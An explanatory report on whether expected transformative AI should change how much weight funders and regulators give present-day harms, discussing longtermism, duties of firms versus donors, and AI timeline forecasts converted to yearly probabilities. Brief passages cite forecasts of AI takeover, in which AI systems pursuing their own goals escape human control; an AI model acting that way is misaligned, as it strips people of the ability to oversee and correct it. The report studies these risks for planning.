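# Should the expected arrival of transformative AI change how much weight present-day harms receive?

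## The question and the four meanings of "weight"

Many people who build, study or fund artificial intelligence expect it to transform the world within years or decades. Meanwhile, malaria, poverty, factory farming and the failures of AI systems already in use cause harm every day. People who share this expectation disagree about how much weight these present-day harms should receive. Some think the harms matter less than they used to, because advanced AI will either end them or make them irrelevant. Others think they matter more, because the rules and habits of the next few years may carry over into a world run with far more capable machines. Funders, regulators and researchers take a position on this even if they leave their plans unchanged.

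A foundation with a fixed sum might have to choose between three proposals. The first would give young children preventive malaria drugs through the rainy season. Such programmes reached 54 million children in 20 countries in 2024, according to the World Health Organization. The second would treat schoolchildren for parasitic worms, in the hope that they grow up healthier and earn more over the following twenty years. The third would campaign for a law against keeping hens in cages. The campaign may well fail, but a law that passes could stay in force for decades. In this report, a fast programme, such as the malaria drugs, delivers its benefit within about a year, and a slow programme, such as deworming, delivers it over many years.

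If the next twenty years resemble the last twenty, the foundation can judge each proposal by who gains, how much and for how long. Now suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will overturn the economy within ten years. The malaria drugs look about as good as before, since this year's rainy season will come before any upheaval. The case for deworming depends partly on wages in a labour market that nobody can now predict. The cage law might become irrelevant if the farms it governs disappear, or it might still protect hens when AI runs the farms.

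Real foundations face versions of this choice. Observers expect people enriched by AI companies to give tens of billions of dollars to charity, according to IHP's *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026), an article in a health-policy newsletter. In July 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for the year to programmes recommended by GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell looks for the most cost-effective ways to improve health in poor countries. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says the main reason was that far more money for such work seems to be on its way. Advances in AI were a secondary reason. If AI makes the world much richer, the need for this kind of giving may shrink, so a fixed sum does more good if spent sooner.

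### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it in roughly this way and described three kinds of system that would probably qualify:

- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change;
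- AI that could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016;
- surveillance, weapons or other AI-based technology advanced enough to drive the change itself.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it by the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and tests for it with the kinds of task psychologists give to people. People usually expect transformative AI to come through AGI, but "AGI" describes an ability, while "transformative AI" describes an effect. An AI that only sped up a few important sciences could transform the world without being general. A general AI could also exist for some years before firms and governments changed much because of it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial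 Intelligence* (2019) points out that older labels such as "human-level AI" imply that human-like or general systems deserve most of the concern.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which transformative AI arrives, so "AGI in 2030" is at best a summary of one. In 2016, Karnofsky thought transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (Conrad, 2026) put the chance of AGI or transformative AI within one to six years at 50% or more. Conrad funds work on alternatives to meat, one of the fields whose plans such an early arrival would disrupt. Colleagues can also disagree, and Coefficient Giving's announcement mentions that two of the people behind it have different timelines.

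A regime is a set of economic, political and technical conditions stable enough to plan by. The transition is the period, which may be sudden or drawn out, in which transformative AI replaces the present regime with a new one. A twenty-year estimate of deworming's effect on earnings assumes that one regime lasts all twenty years. Mousa (2026), in *Coefficient Giving RFP*, observes that global health philanthropy as a whole has assumed "relative continuity with the past".

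No one knows what a later regime would look like, but Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* sketches several possibilities. In one, AI produces decades of biomedical progress in a few years, and the hard part becomes getting treatments approved and delivered to the poor. In another, growth is so fast that ending poverty becomes technically possible, but the gains may not reach poor countries. In a third, automation takes over the call-centre and software work that poor countries sell abroad, and companies bring their factories home. The benefit of treating a child for worms today would be different in each scenario, and in the third there may be no job in which to earn the extra wage.

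A present-day harm is harm to people or animals that occurs now or in the next few years, whether or not AI causes it. Examples include malaria deaths, the suffering of caged hens, and the wrongs of current AI systems, such as the discriminatory algorithms used in British visa selection that Stix and Maas (2021) mention in *Bridging the Gap*. Writers tend to discuss harms from AI separately from other harms, but the same doubt about when transformative AI will arrive bears on both. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) says that if the case for speculative AI threats weakens, then poverty, global health and climate change gain in relative priority, along with the immediate harms of AI.

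### Four things "weight" can mean

The word "weight" causes much of the trouble, because it has at least four meanings and people seldom specify which they intend.

Moral weight is how much a harm matters in itself, apart from what we should do about it. If a four-year-old in Burkina Faso dies of malaria this autumn, expecting AGI in five years is no reason to think the child's death matters less.

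The size of the stakes is the amount of harm, which depends on how many it affects, how badly and for how long. WHO estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, most of them children under five. At that rate, it would kill about 30 million people over fifty years. If AI-designed drugs and vaccines ended the disease after ten years, it would kill about 6 million. Expecting this would lower the estimated stakes by four-fifths without changing how much each death matters.

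"Weight" can also mean the value of extra effort, which is how much one more dollar or hour of work achieves. This value can be low even for an enormous problem if nobody knows how to solve it or others already fund it well. Coefficient Giving sets a minimum for its global health and wellbeing grants. Until July 2026, each dollar had to do about as much good as giving $2,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year. The foundation then halved the requirement to $1,000, which it equates with buying a year of healthy life for $100.

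The last meaning of "weight" is the share of attention or money that a harm receives. If a regulator with ten investigators moves three of them from biased hiring software to testing new AI models, it has cut the share for hiring software, whatever it believes about the job applicants.

Coefficient Giving's decision shows that the four kinds of weight do not always change together. The share going to GiveWell's programmes rose more than fivefold. The value of the last dollar fell because a larger budget also funds less cost-effective opportunities. The number of children at risk of malaria did not change, and none of the foundation's stated reasons concerned how much a child's life is worth.

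A claim about one kind of weight therefore does not establish a claim about another. In the argument "AI will cure malaria within ten years, so malaria matters less now," the premise, if true, concerns the stakes after the tenth year. It does not change the moral weight of a child who falls ill next month, and it barely changes what preventive drugs achieve this season. It may even be a reason to raise malaria's share of this year's spending, which is how Coefficient Giving reasoned about its fixed budget.

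The reverse inference, from moral weight to budget share, also fails. A child's death matters as much as ever, but it doesn't follow that the malaria budget should stay the same, because an extra dollar might do more elsewhere. A funder who moves that dollar need not think the child matters any less, and critics who treat a cut in the malaria budget as proof of indifference are also confusing budget share with moral weight. An AI catastrophe would be larger than malaria, but that difference in stakes doesn't justify moving the money unless someone also shows that the next dollar would make the catastrophe less likely.

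AI can weaken the case for putting more effort into a project in two ways. It undercuts the project if it reduces what the project achieves, and outweighs it if work on AI achieves more. AI could easily undercut deworming, because much of the benefit comes years later. It can hardly undercut this season's malaria drugs, though a funder might still judge that work on AI outweighs them.

### Why "near-term versus long-term" hides the disagreement

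Writers on AI policy usually describe the dispute as one between near-term and long-term concerns. It has set AI ethics researchers against AI safety researchers, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out the complaint that distant risks divert resources from harms already happening. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that the two labels combine four matters on which people can differ separately: capabilities (today's AI systems or much more advanced ones), impacts (effects on society now or much further ahead), certainty (well-understood problems or speculative ones) and extremity (effects of every size or only the very large). All four are matters of degree. The first two concern time, while certainty and extremity are closer to people's reasons for picking one problem over another.

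Even careful authors switch between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2017 guide to AI policy by Miles Brundage that defines near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. An issue can meet both descriptions or neither. Researchers who sort problems into these two categories may overlook the lasting effects of present systems. For example, if the algorithms now in use entrench an inequality that nobody can later undo, the capability is current but the impact is long-term.

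The labels also lead people to argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, to answer the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about it. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the dispute as a disagreement over how important and tractable it was to work on the risk then. In terms of weight, that is mostly a disagreement about the value of extra effort, which a survey about dates could not settle.

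Prunkl and Whittlestone devised the dimensions for AI research, but they are also useful for the foundation's proposals. The malaria drugs bring immediate, well-understood benefits against a very large harm, so "near-term" does not mean "small". The cage law addresses a present-day harm, but most of its effect, if it has any, would come over decades and is hard to predict.

Disagreements about the four dimensions are partly moral and partly empirical. People disagree morally about whether they owe more to those alive now than to those who will live later, and about whether the worst off should come first. Someone who puts the worst off first may choose to work on fairness regardless of the forecasts. The empirical disagreements include how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can do useful work on transformative AI before it arrives.

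### The case for less weight and the case for more

The case that near AGI lowers the weight of present harms starts with programmes whose benefits arrive slowly. If AGI comes soon and goes well, cures and new wealth will reach the people these programmes aim to help, and if it goes badly, those people may not be alive to benefit. Either way, the later years of a slow programme add little. A forum post, *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people*, draws this conclusion about deworming and other efforts to raise incomes over many years. Decisions about AI may also shape everything that comes afterwards, so a dollar or a career spent on them could achieve more than one spent on any harm that AI is about to end. The argument about slow programmes does not apply to relief that works at once. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025), by a pseudonymous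 biologist, considers both the good and the terrible outcome and finds in each a reason to give heavily to global health straight away.

The opposite case is that present conditions shape what comes later. Stix and Maas argue that AI policy is a young field that will become harder to change as public perceptions and interests settle, so early choices could lock in how people understand and govern AI. They add that harms such as surveillance may grow with the technology, and that today's problems affect how vulnerable society will be to later and greater dangers. The argument also applies outside AI policy. Conrad suggests that if AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, regulation becomes a more important obstacle and advocacy now becomes more valuable. Clinical trial sites and drug regulators in poor countries take years to build, and they could affect who gets the treatments that AI discovers.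 On this view, a harm left uncorrected before the transition may continue after it on a larger scale, and the years before it are the easiest time to act.

Each case mixes moral premises with forecasts and guesses about what lasts, so it helps to examine them separately. The moral reasons come first, since only some of them can depend on timelines. The next step is to turn forecasts into a probability for each year, which lets a funder discount benefits due after the transition. The size of that discount depends on whether advanced AI would really end the harm or make it irrelevant, whether today's norms and institutions would outlast the transition, and whether damage from current AI could feed later risks. The history of earlier norms and laws offers some evidence on whether today's would last. The remaining topics are whether concern about future AI actually crowds out attention to present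 harms, and how to divide money and effort.

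## Deciding which moral reasons can depend on timelines

A funder or regulator should ask what kind of claim a harmed person has, and against whom, before asking when transformative AI will arrive. A child who catches malaria needs help from anyone able to give it, but no foreign donor has wronged that child. A teenager whom a chatbot has encouraged to self-harm also needs help, and has a complaint against one company in particular. A forecast about AI can greatly change a donor's reasons for helping the child, but it has much less effect on what the company owes the teenager.

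### Why a date alone changes nothing

Most moral philosophers accept temporal neutrality, the view that the date of a harm does not in itself affect how much it counts. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness, though he acknowledged that our effects on later people are less certain. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, who founded the economic theory of saving, called it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) quotes both.

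Parfit makes the fullest argument in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. If we discounted welfare by 5% for each year of delay, one death next year would count for more than a thousand deaths in 200 years. We do have good reasons to worry less about remote effects, which may never happen, for instance, or may fall on richer people who can cope better. But these reasons correspond only roughly to delay, so Parfit thinks we should count each of them directly. Our obligations also tend to be weaker toward people who are farther away, but nobody proposes discounting their welfare by some percentage per yard. According to Mintz-Woo's *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019), the philosopher John Broome takes a similar view.

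Parfit gives the example of radiation that might leak from a store in 400 years. If we expect doctors to have a remedy by then, we should expect fewer deaths, but any that do happen matter as much as deaths today. The same applies to malaria deaths if we expect AI to produce a vaccine. A timeline can therefore matter only through probabilities and consequences. It can change the chance that a harm occurs, the chance that a programme makes any difference to it (which Mintz-Woo would build into a discount rate), and what else the same money could do.

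Neutrality also rules out preferring a child this winter to a child in 2126 merely because the first is alive now, so it doesn't automatically give present-day harms more weight.

The view has opponents, especially among economists. In one survey of academic experts on discounting, only 38% agreed that the discount rate should be zero once uncertainty and growing wealth are set aside. One argument opponents make is that invested money grows, so perfect neutrality requires earlier people to save a great deal for later people who will be richer.

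Lloyd (2021) dissents more radically in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, and thinks nearness in time strengthens the duty to save people roughly as family ties do. Lloyd imagines someone in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, the other 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people Lloyd has asked would save the 5,000. In a 2003 survey, the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives a century from now to be as good as one saving 100 this year. Some respondents may simply have doubted that the later lives would be saved.

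This dissent makes only a limited difference here. The survey answer works out at about 1.2% a year, or about 12% over a decade, and decisions about AI usually involve much larger uncertainties. Lloyd's view also gives extra weight to people in danger now regardless of what anyone expects from AI, so under that view a short timeline is no reason to care less about them.

### The argument for strong longtermism

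If dates don't matter in themselves, the sheer number of people who may live later starts to look decisive. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that effects on the far future, meaning roughly everything more than a century away, are the most important feature of the most important decisions people face today. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. Greaves and MacAskill call this near-essential, since even a modest yearly discount on welfare would sink the argument.
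2. The expected number of future beings is enormous. Their main estimate is 10^24, which allows for space settlement and conscious machines. Their most restricted estimate, for a civilisation that never leaves Earth, is 10^14.
3. Some actions today can change which of several very long-lasting states the world settles into. Humanity might survive or die out, for example, and a superintelligent AI with good or bad goals might end up in control.
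4. The value of an option is its expected value: the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together.
5. When a great deal is at stake, and neither a serious moral constraint nor a large personal sacrifice stands in the way, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

The first four premises concern what would be best, and the fifth turns that into a claim about what people ought to do.

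Spending $100 on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives, or one life per $4,000. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. The $1 billion would therefore reduce the risk by one in 100,000. If there would otherwise be 10^14 future lives, that saves a billion lives in expectation, or 100 for each $100 spent. On their main estimate of the number of future lives, each $100 saves a trillion. They acknowledge that no hard evidence supports the inputs for AI.

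With ratios like these, near-term effects can hardly change which option is best. In a 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill said that one can often start by ignoring the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years. This claim alarms people who work on malaria or biased algorithms more than any other, but it applies only to finding the best use of resources that someone is free to move. Examples are money that a society or philanthropist could spend on any cause, and a person's choice of career. Greaves and MacAskill deny that the good we can do in the near future is small in absolute terms. Their formal argument also counts only the far-future benefits available without net harm in the near future, so it does not justify hurting people now.

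The argument contains no AI timeline either. Its figure for catastrophe covers a century. Timelines affect the third premise. If AI will settle the world's long-run state within ten years, the chance to influence the outcome will soon pass. If it won't do so for eighty years, a donor might do better to invest the money and wait, an option Greaves and MacAskill discuss. A short timeline gives longtermists a reason to hurry, but it doesn't show that longtermism is true.

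Some readers will reject the figures for extinction because they see no loss in future people never existing. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI takeover could leave a huge population in existence and change how well those people's lives go. Someone who is indifferent to extinction could still care about that.

### Prediction, cluelessness and tiny probabilities

The third premise is the most open to challenge. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether our ability to predict the effects of our actions shrinks faster than the importance of the future grows. Political and economic forecasts become less accurate over longer periods, and it is hard to find anyone in history who foresaw the effects of their actions centuries later.

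Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health work in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending the money on preventing a catastrophe would, on a cautious estimate, lower its probability by two in a hundred trillion. The value of that reduction depends on how likely later events are to cancel its effect, as a second catastrophe might by destroying the civilisation we saved. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper calls these exogenous nullifying events. Tarsney calculates that, in a model where humanity spreads to other stars, preventing catastrophe has the higher expected value if the yearly chance of such an event is below about one in 7,400. On some views of the world that Tarsney finds plausible, it has the higher expected value only because of minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

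Expecting AI soon makes this challenge less severe than one might think. If the transition has a 50% chance of erasing whatever we achieve before it, that only halves the expected value, because the transition happens once, whereas Tarsney's threshold applies to a risk that recurs every year. And if AI then keeps the world in whatever state it is in, a donor has to predict events only as far as the transition. Whether AI would do this, or whether effects would fade as they usually do, is a separate and largely empirical question.

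Cluelessness, or having no idea whether an action will make the far future better or worse, is a deeper worry than poor forecasting. Greaves and MacAskill think it is harmless for everyday choices. Going shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday may change who is born in 2300, but the change is as likely to be good as bad, so the possibilities cancel out. AI safety research, by contrast, has an intended effect, and they think it is too pessimistic to say that the research is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

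Cases are harder when we have overlooked something big. A medieval philanthropist who wanted to help the distant future might have paid to spread Christianity by force, without considering science. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can still choose reasonably among the options and considerations they know about. They also calculate how pessimistic the assumptions would have to be for bednets to do more good. If there will be 10^14 future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance, then $100 would save 0.001 lives. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious.

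Their calculation answers someone who thinks the benefits are smaller than claimed. It is a weaker answer to someone who thinks safety research may also speed up the development of dangerous systems, since that person doubts whether the expected benefit is positive at all. But this cluelessness objection favours malaria programmes only if we are entitled to set aside their effects on the world of 2200, which nobody can trace either.

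The remaining objection is that the argument is fanatical, because it lets tiny probabilities of vast value override everything else. Suppose you could either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their case to fail. They reply that any theory that refuses such gambles must at some point prefer one prize to a slightly less likely one, however much larger the second is, and that this also seems hard to defend. They add that the probabilities may be less extreme than the objection requires. On their figures, a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety gets a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, and people wear cycle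 helmets to guard against smaller risks than that.

An individual's share is much smaller, since a $10,000 gift buys a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. This supports the suggestion by Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, that the standard case may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. The forecast matters here. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% rather than 0.1%, the same gift buys a one-in-a-hundred-million chance. That is ten times the protection that Greaves and MacAskill attribute to wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, so people who hold such forecasts are not obviously fanatics.

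So for money that someone is free to give to anything, longtermism remains a serious contender, though its strength depends on numbers that reasonable people dispute. It is much less clear how far longtermism extends beyond such money. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the usual arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, not the more expansive view.

### Claims that expected-value sums leave out

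The fifth premise applies only where there is no serious moral constraint. Many present-day harms involve such constraints, so it is worth asking whether a short timeline could loosen each constraint.

A company whose product injures people has a duty to stop causing the injuries and to put right, as far as it can, those it has already caused. This duty comes from what the company did, which no forecast changes. The best opposing argument is that the stakes could be high enough to override the duty. As *In defense of stakes sensitivity* points out, moderate deontologists allow even the most serious duties to give way when enough depends on it. If catastrophe were three years away and a company's engineers were among the few people able to prevent it, perhaps they should finish that work before repairing a harmful chatbot.

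But the argument succeeds only if the danger is real, these engineers can reduce it, and the company has no other way to meet its duty. Even then, the company would still owe something for failing to meet that duty, just as a person who breaks a promise to save a drowning stranger still owes an explanation and should cover any loss.

A right is a claim that others must respect even when violating it would do somewhat more good. According to Mintz-Woo, the philosopher Simon Caney thinks that threats to human rights call for the same action whether the harm is 85% likely or certain. On that view, forecasts make little difference to what we should do. One can still argue that people threatened by an AI catastrophe have a right to life that outweighs lesser rights. This is a good argument when deciding how to divide the staff and money available for protecting people. But it doesn't justify a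 government in using software that discriminates against visa applicants, because the government can respect their rights just by no longer using it.

**Justice to identifiable victims.** When miners are trapped underground, hardly anyone asks whether the rescue money would save more lives if spent on road barriers. Some philosophers go further and deny that tiny benefits to a vast number of people can outweigh a large benefit to one person. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One more soldier makes almost no difference to any particular person, yet the Briton seems to have a duty to fight. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

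A short timeline can weaken this reason more than the others, because the potential victims of AI would then include people who are already alive, such as the malaria patient. But on the figures above, $1 billion of safety work would lower each living person's risk by one in 100,000, which is much less than a dying patient gains from treatment. The appeal to identified victims also leaves out part of global health, since preventive malaria drugs save children whom nobody can name, even afterwards.

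**The special obligations of governments.** A government owes its own citizens more than it owes strangers, and Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* explores whether a similar partiality could justify favouring people nearer in time. Parfit thinks a government may put its own citizens first when it hands out benefits, but may not move nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead. He thinks the same limit may apply to grave harms to people who live much later.

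The strongest argument that a short timeline could release a government from what it owes citizens now is a comparison with wartime, when most people accept that ordinary services must shrink to protect the same citizens from something worse. A regulator that moves three of its ten investigators from hiring software to new AI models might be acting well within its duties. If it moved all ten, nobody would enforce the law that protects job applicants. To justify that, the regulator would need authority from the legislature that gave it the job, as well as a forecast.

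### A developer and a donor

Suppose a company's companion chatbot has encouraged some teenagers to hurt themselves, and the company's own records show the pattern. Fixing the chatbot properly would take twenty safety engineers six months. An executive wants those engineers to work on the next model instead, arguing that AGI will arrive within three years and that its safety matters far more than one flawed product.

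The company can switch the chatbot off for teenagers today, which would lose revenue but take almost no engineering time. So even if the executive is right about AGI and about where those twenty engineers would do the most good, the conclusion doesn't follow. The executive has presented lost sales as if they were lost safety research. Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that someone considering an atrocity for the sake of the future nearly always has a permissible way to achieve about as much long-term good. Since the company profits from the chatbot, it is also a poor judge of whether an emergency excuses keeping it available to teenagers.

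Suppose the executive offers to compensate the victims later, when AI has made the company immensely rich. Parfit considered a similar argument about future injuries. Money set aside now can grow, so it costs less today to guarantee compensation in twenty years than compensation next year. But this matters only if the company has made a binding commitment to pay and keeps records of who was hurt. And a teenager who has died can't be compensated. If anything, a short timeline is a reason to settle claims sooner, while the courts and the company are still able to do it.

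Timelines can properly influence how the company does its duty. If it plans to replace the model within months, it might withdraw the old one instead of making an expensive repair. Or it might put its engineers on a fix that would also protect users of the next model. But it can't treat the injured teenagers as one more cause competing for its budget.

Suppose a donor has $10,000 and has never met, employed or harmed any of the people it might help. Bednets bought with the money would save about 2.5 lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, giving it to AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in ten billion. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, that is worth 0.8 lives, fewer than the bednets would save. If the donor puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% instead of 0.1%, the gift to AI safety is worth 8 lives, which is more than the bednets would save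 even if future generations are ignored. If 10^14 future lives are included, the gift is worth 10,000 lives even on the cautious figures.

The timeline matters a great deal to a donor who counts only people now living, because a catastrophe in 2032 could kill nearly all of them, while one in 2100 would come too late to kill most of them. A donor who counts everyone equally, whenever they live, cares less about the date and more about whether now is the time when money can still prevent the catastrophe. Either donor can base the decision on a forecast, because no child at risk of malaria has a claim on this $10,000 that others in need lack. A critic may think the donor has misjudged the odds, but should not accuse the donor of wronging the child.

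The typical error is to use a donor's reasoning to excuse someone who has a duty. It is easy to make because so much writing about the long-term future addresses people who are giving money away. Cargill and John (2021), in *The Long View*, a collection from an organisation that advises major donors, summarise one chapter as showing that improving the world's long-run course is vastly more important than anything we can do to improve the world today. That may be sound advice for a philanthropist choosing a cause, but a chief executive who repeats it about people the company is injuring is using it as an excuse.

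A quick test is to ask whether the victim would still have been harmed if the person deciding had never existed. The malaria patient would have been, but the chatbot's victims would not. The test misses duties that come from a promise or a public office, so it can't show that a regulator, or a foundation that has told a clinic to count on five years of funding, has no such duty. A person can also be responsible for some harms and not others. A founder who made a fortune from the chatbot and now gives it away may choose freely between malaria and AI safety, but only with what is left after compensating the people the chatbot hurt.

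## Turning AI forecasts into a probability for each year

A donor choosing between malaria and AI safety needs to know how likely transformative AI is to arrive in each of the next ten or twenty years. Published forecasts seldom come in that form. Most give a single year or the chance of an event within three years, and the event varies from the arrival of an AI that can do office work to the arrival of one that nobody can switch off.

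### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The slowest of the prominent forecasts comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

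The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. With a one-in-five chance that it doesn't, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians of a group's forecasts don't multiply exactly. The question was also awkward because panellists had to predict their own panel's verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, needed a correction because of an error about a question framed that way.

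The forecasting platform Metaculus predicts a much earlier arrival. In mid-2026 its median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, with half the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. However, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, points out that Metaculus's definition requires robotic skills, which many office jobs don't need, but doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or come up with new scientific ideas. A system could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

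Leaders of AI companies expect AGI sooner still. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). In June, he had said "three to five years", according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, went further in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human team without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat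 under 50%.

The group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the forecasters had previously been unclear about this. A funder has to adjust the forecasts for a possible slowdown. For example, a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays white-collar automation past 2027 would reduce the 35–65% to roughly 25–45%.

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the autumn he gave a forecast for a different event, telling an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). He puts the risk at about 10% for the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Over three years, he puts it near 50% if the laboratories take no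 proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

A takeover here means that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes this definition. A takeover is a narrower event than the arrival of very capable AI. On a podcast (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if there is no slowdown. That is about three times the chance he gives to a takeover in the same year.

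Different definitions explain only part of the spread in dates. The panel's AGI and the AI Futures Project's white-collar automation are quite similar milestones, but the two groups' forecasts for them are about twenty years apart.

### How earlier forecasts did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Anyone who had taken a leader's "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

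Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

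Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a different survey were mostly close. Forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7%. They were clearly wrong only on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

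This record is a good reason to move the panel's date for AI capabilities earlier, although we can't infer from it how much earlier. It is a much weaker reason to move the date at which the economy changes.

Forecasts moved both later and earlier in 2025 and 2026, and a foundation that reset its five-year budget after each change would have revised it several times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows members of the AI Futures Project moving their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a laboratory's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The Metaculus median for general AI moved two years later, to 2033, in the year to February 2026, and then more than two years earlier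 by the summer.

### From a median to a yearly probability

The hazard rate is the probability that the transition comes in a given year if it has not come before. The simplest assumption is that this rate, h, is the same every year. The chance of getting through one year without a transition is then 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. If the median is T years away, that chance must be one half:

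(1 − h)^T = 1/2

1 − h = 2^(−1/T)

h = 1 − 2^(−1/T)

The forum post *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* made this calculation in 2022 for two forecasts from that time. A median arrival date 18 years away gave a probability of 3.8% a year, and one 37 years away gave 1.9%. The medians people quote now give a much wider range of yearly probabilities.

| Years to the median | Hazard rate per year | Chance within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
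|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.3% | 82% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 24 | 2.8% | 13% | 25% | 44% |

Two years is the early end of Hassabis's range, and five years is about a year later than the Metaculus median. The twenty-four-year figure uses the expert panel's date of 2050 as given. Using 2057 instead lowers the rate to 2.2%.

Dividing 50% by the number of years to the median gives too low a probability for each year. For a five-year median, it gives 10% a year, which amounts to only a 41% chance over five years because each year's 10% applies only if the transition hasn't already happened.

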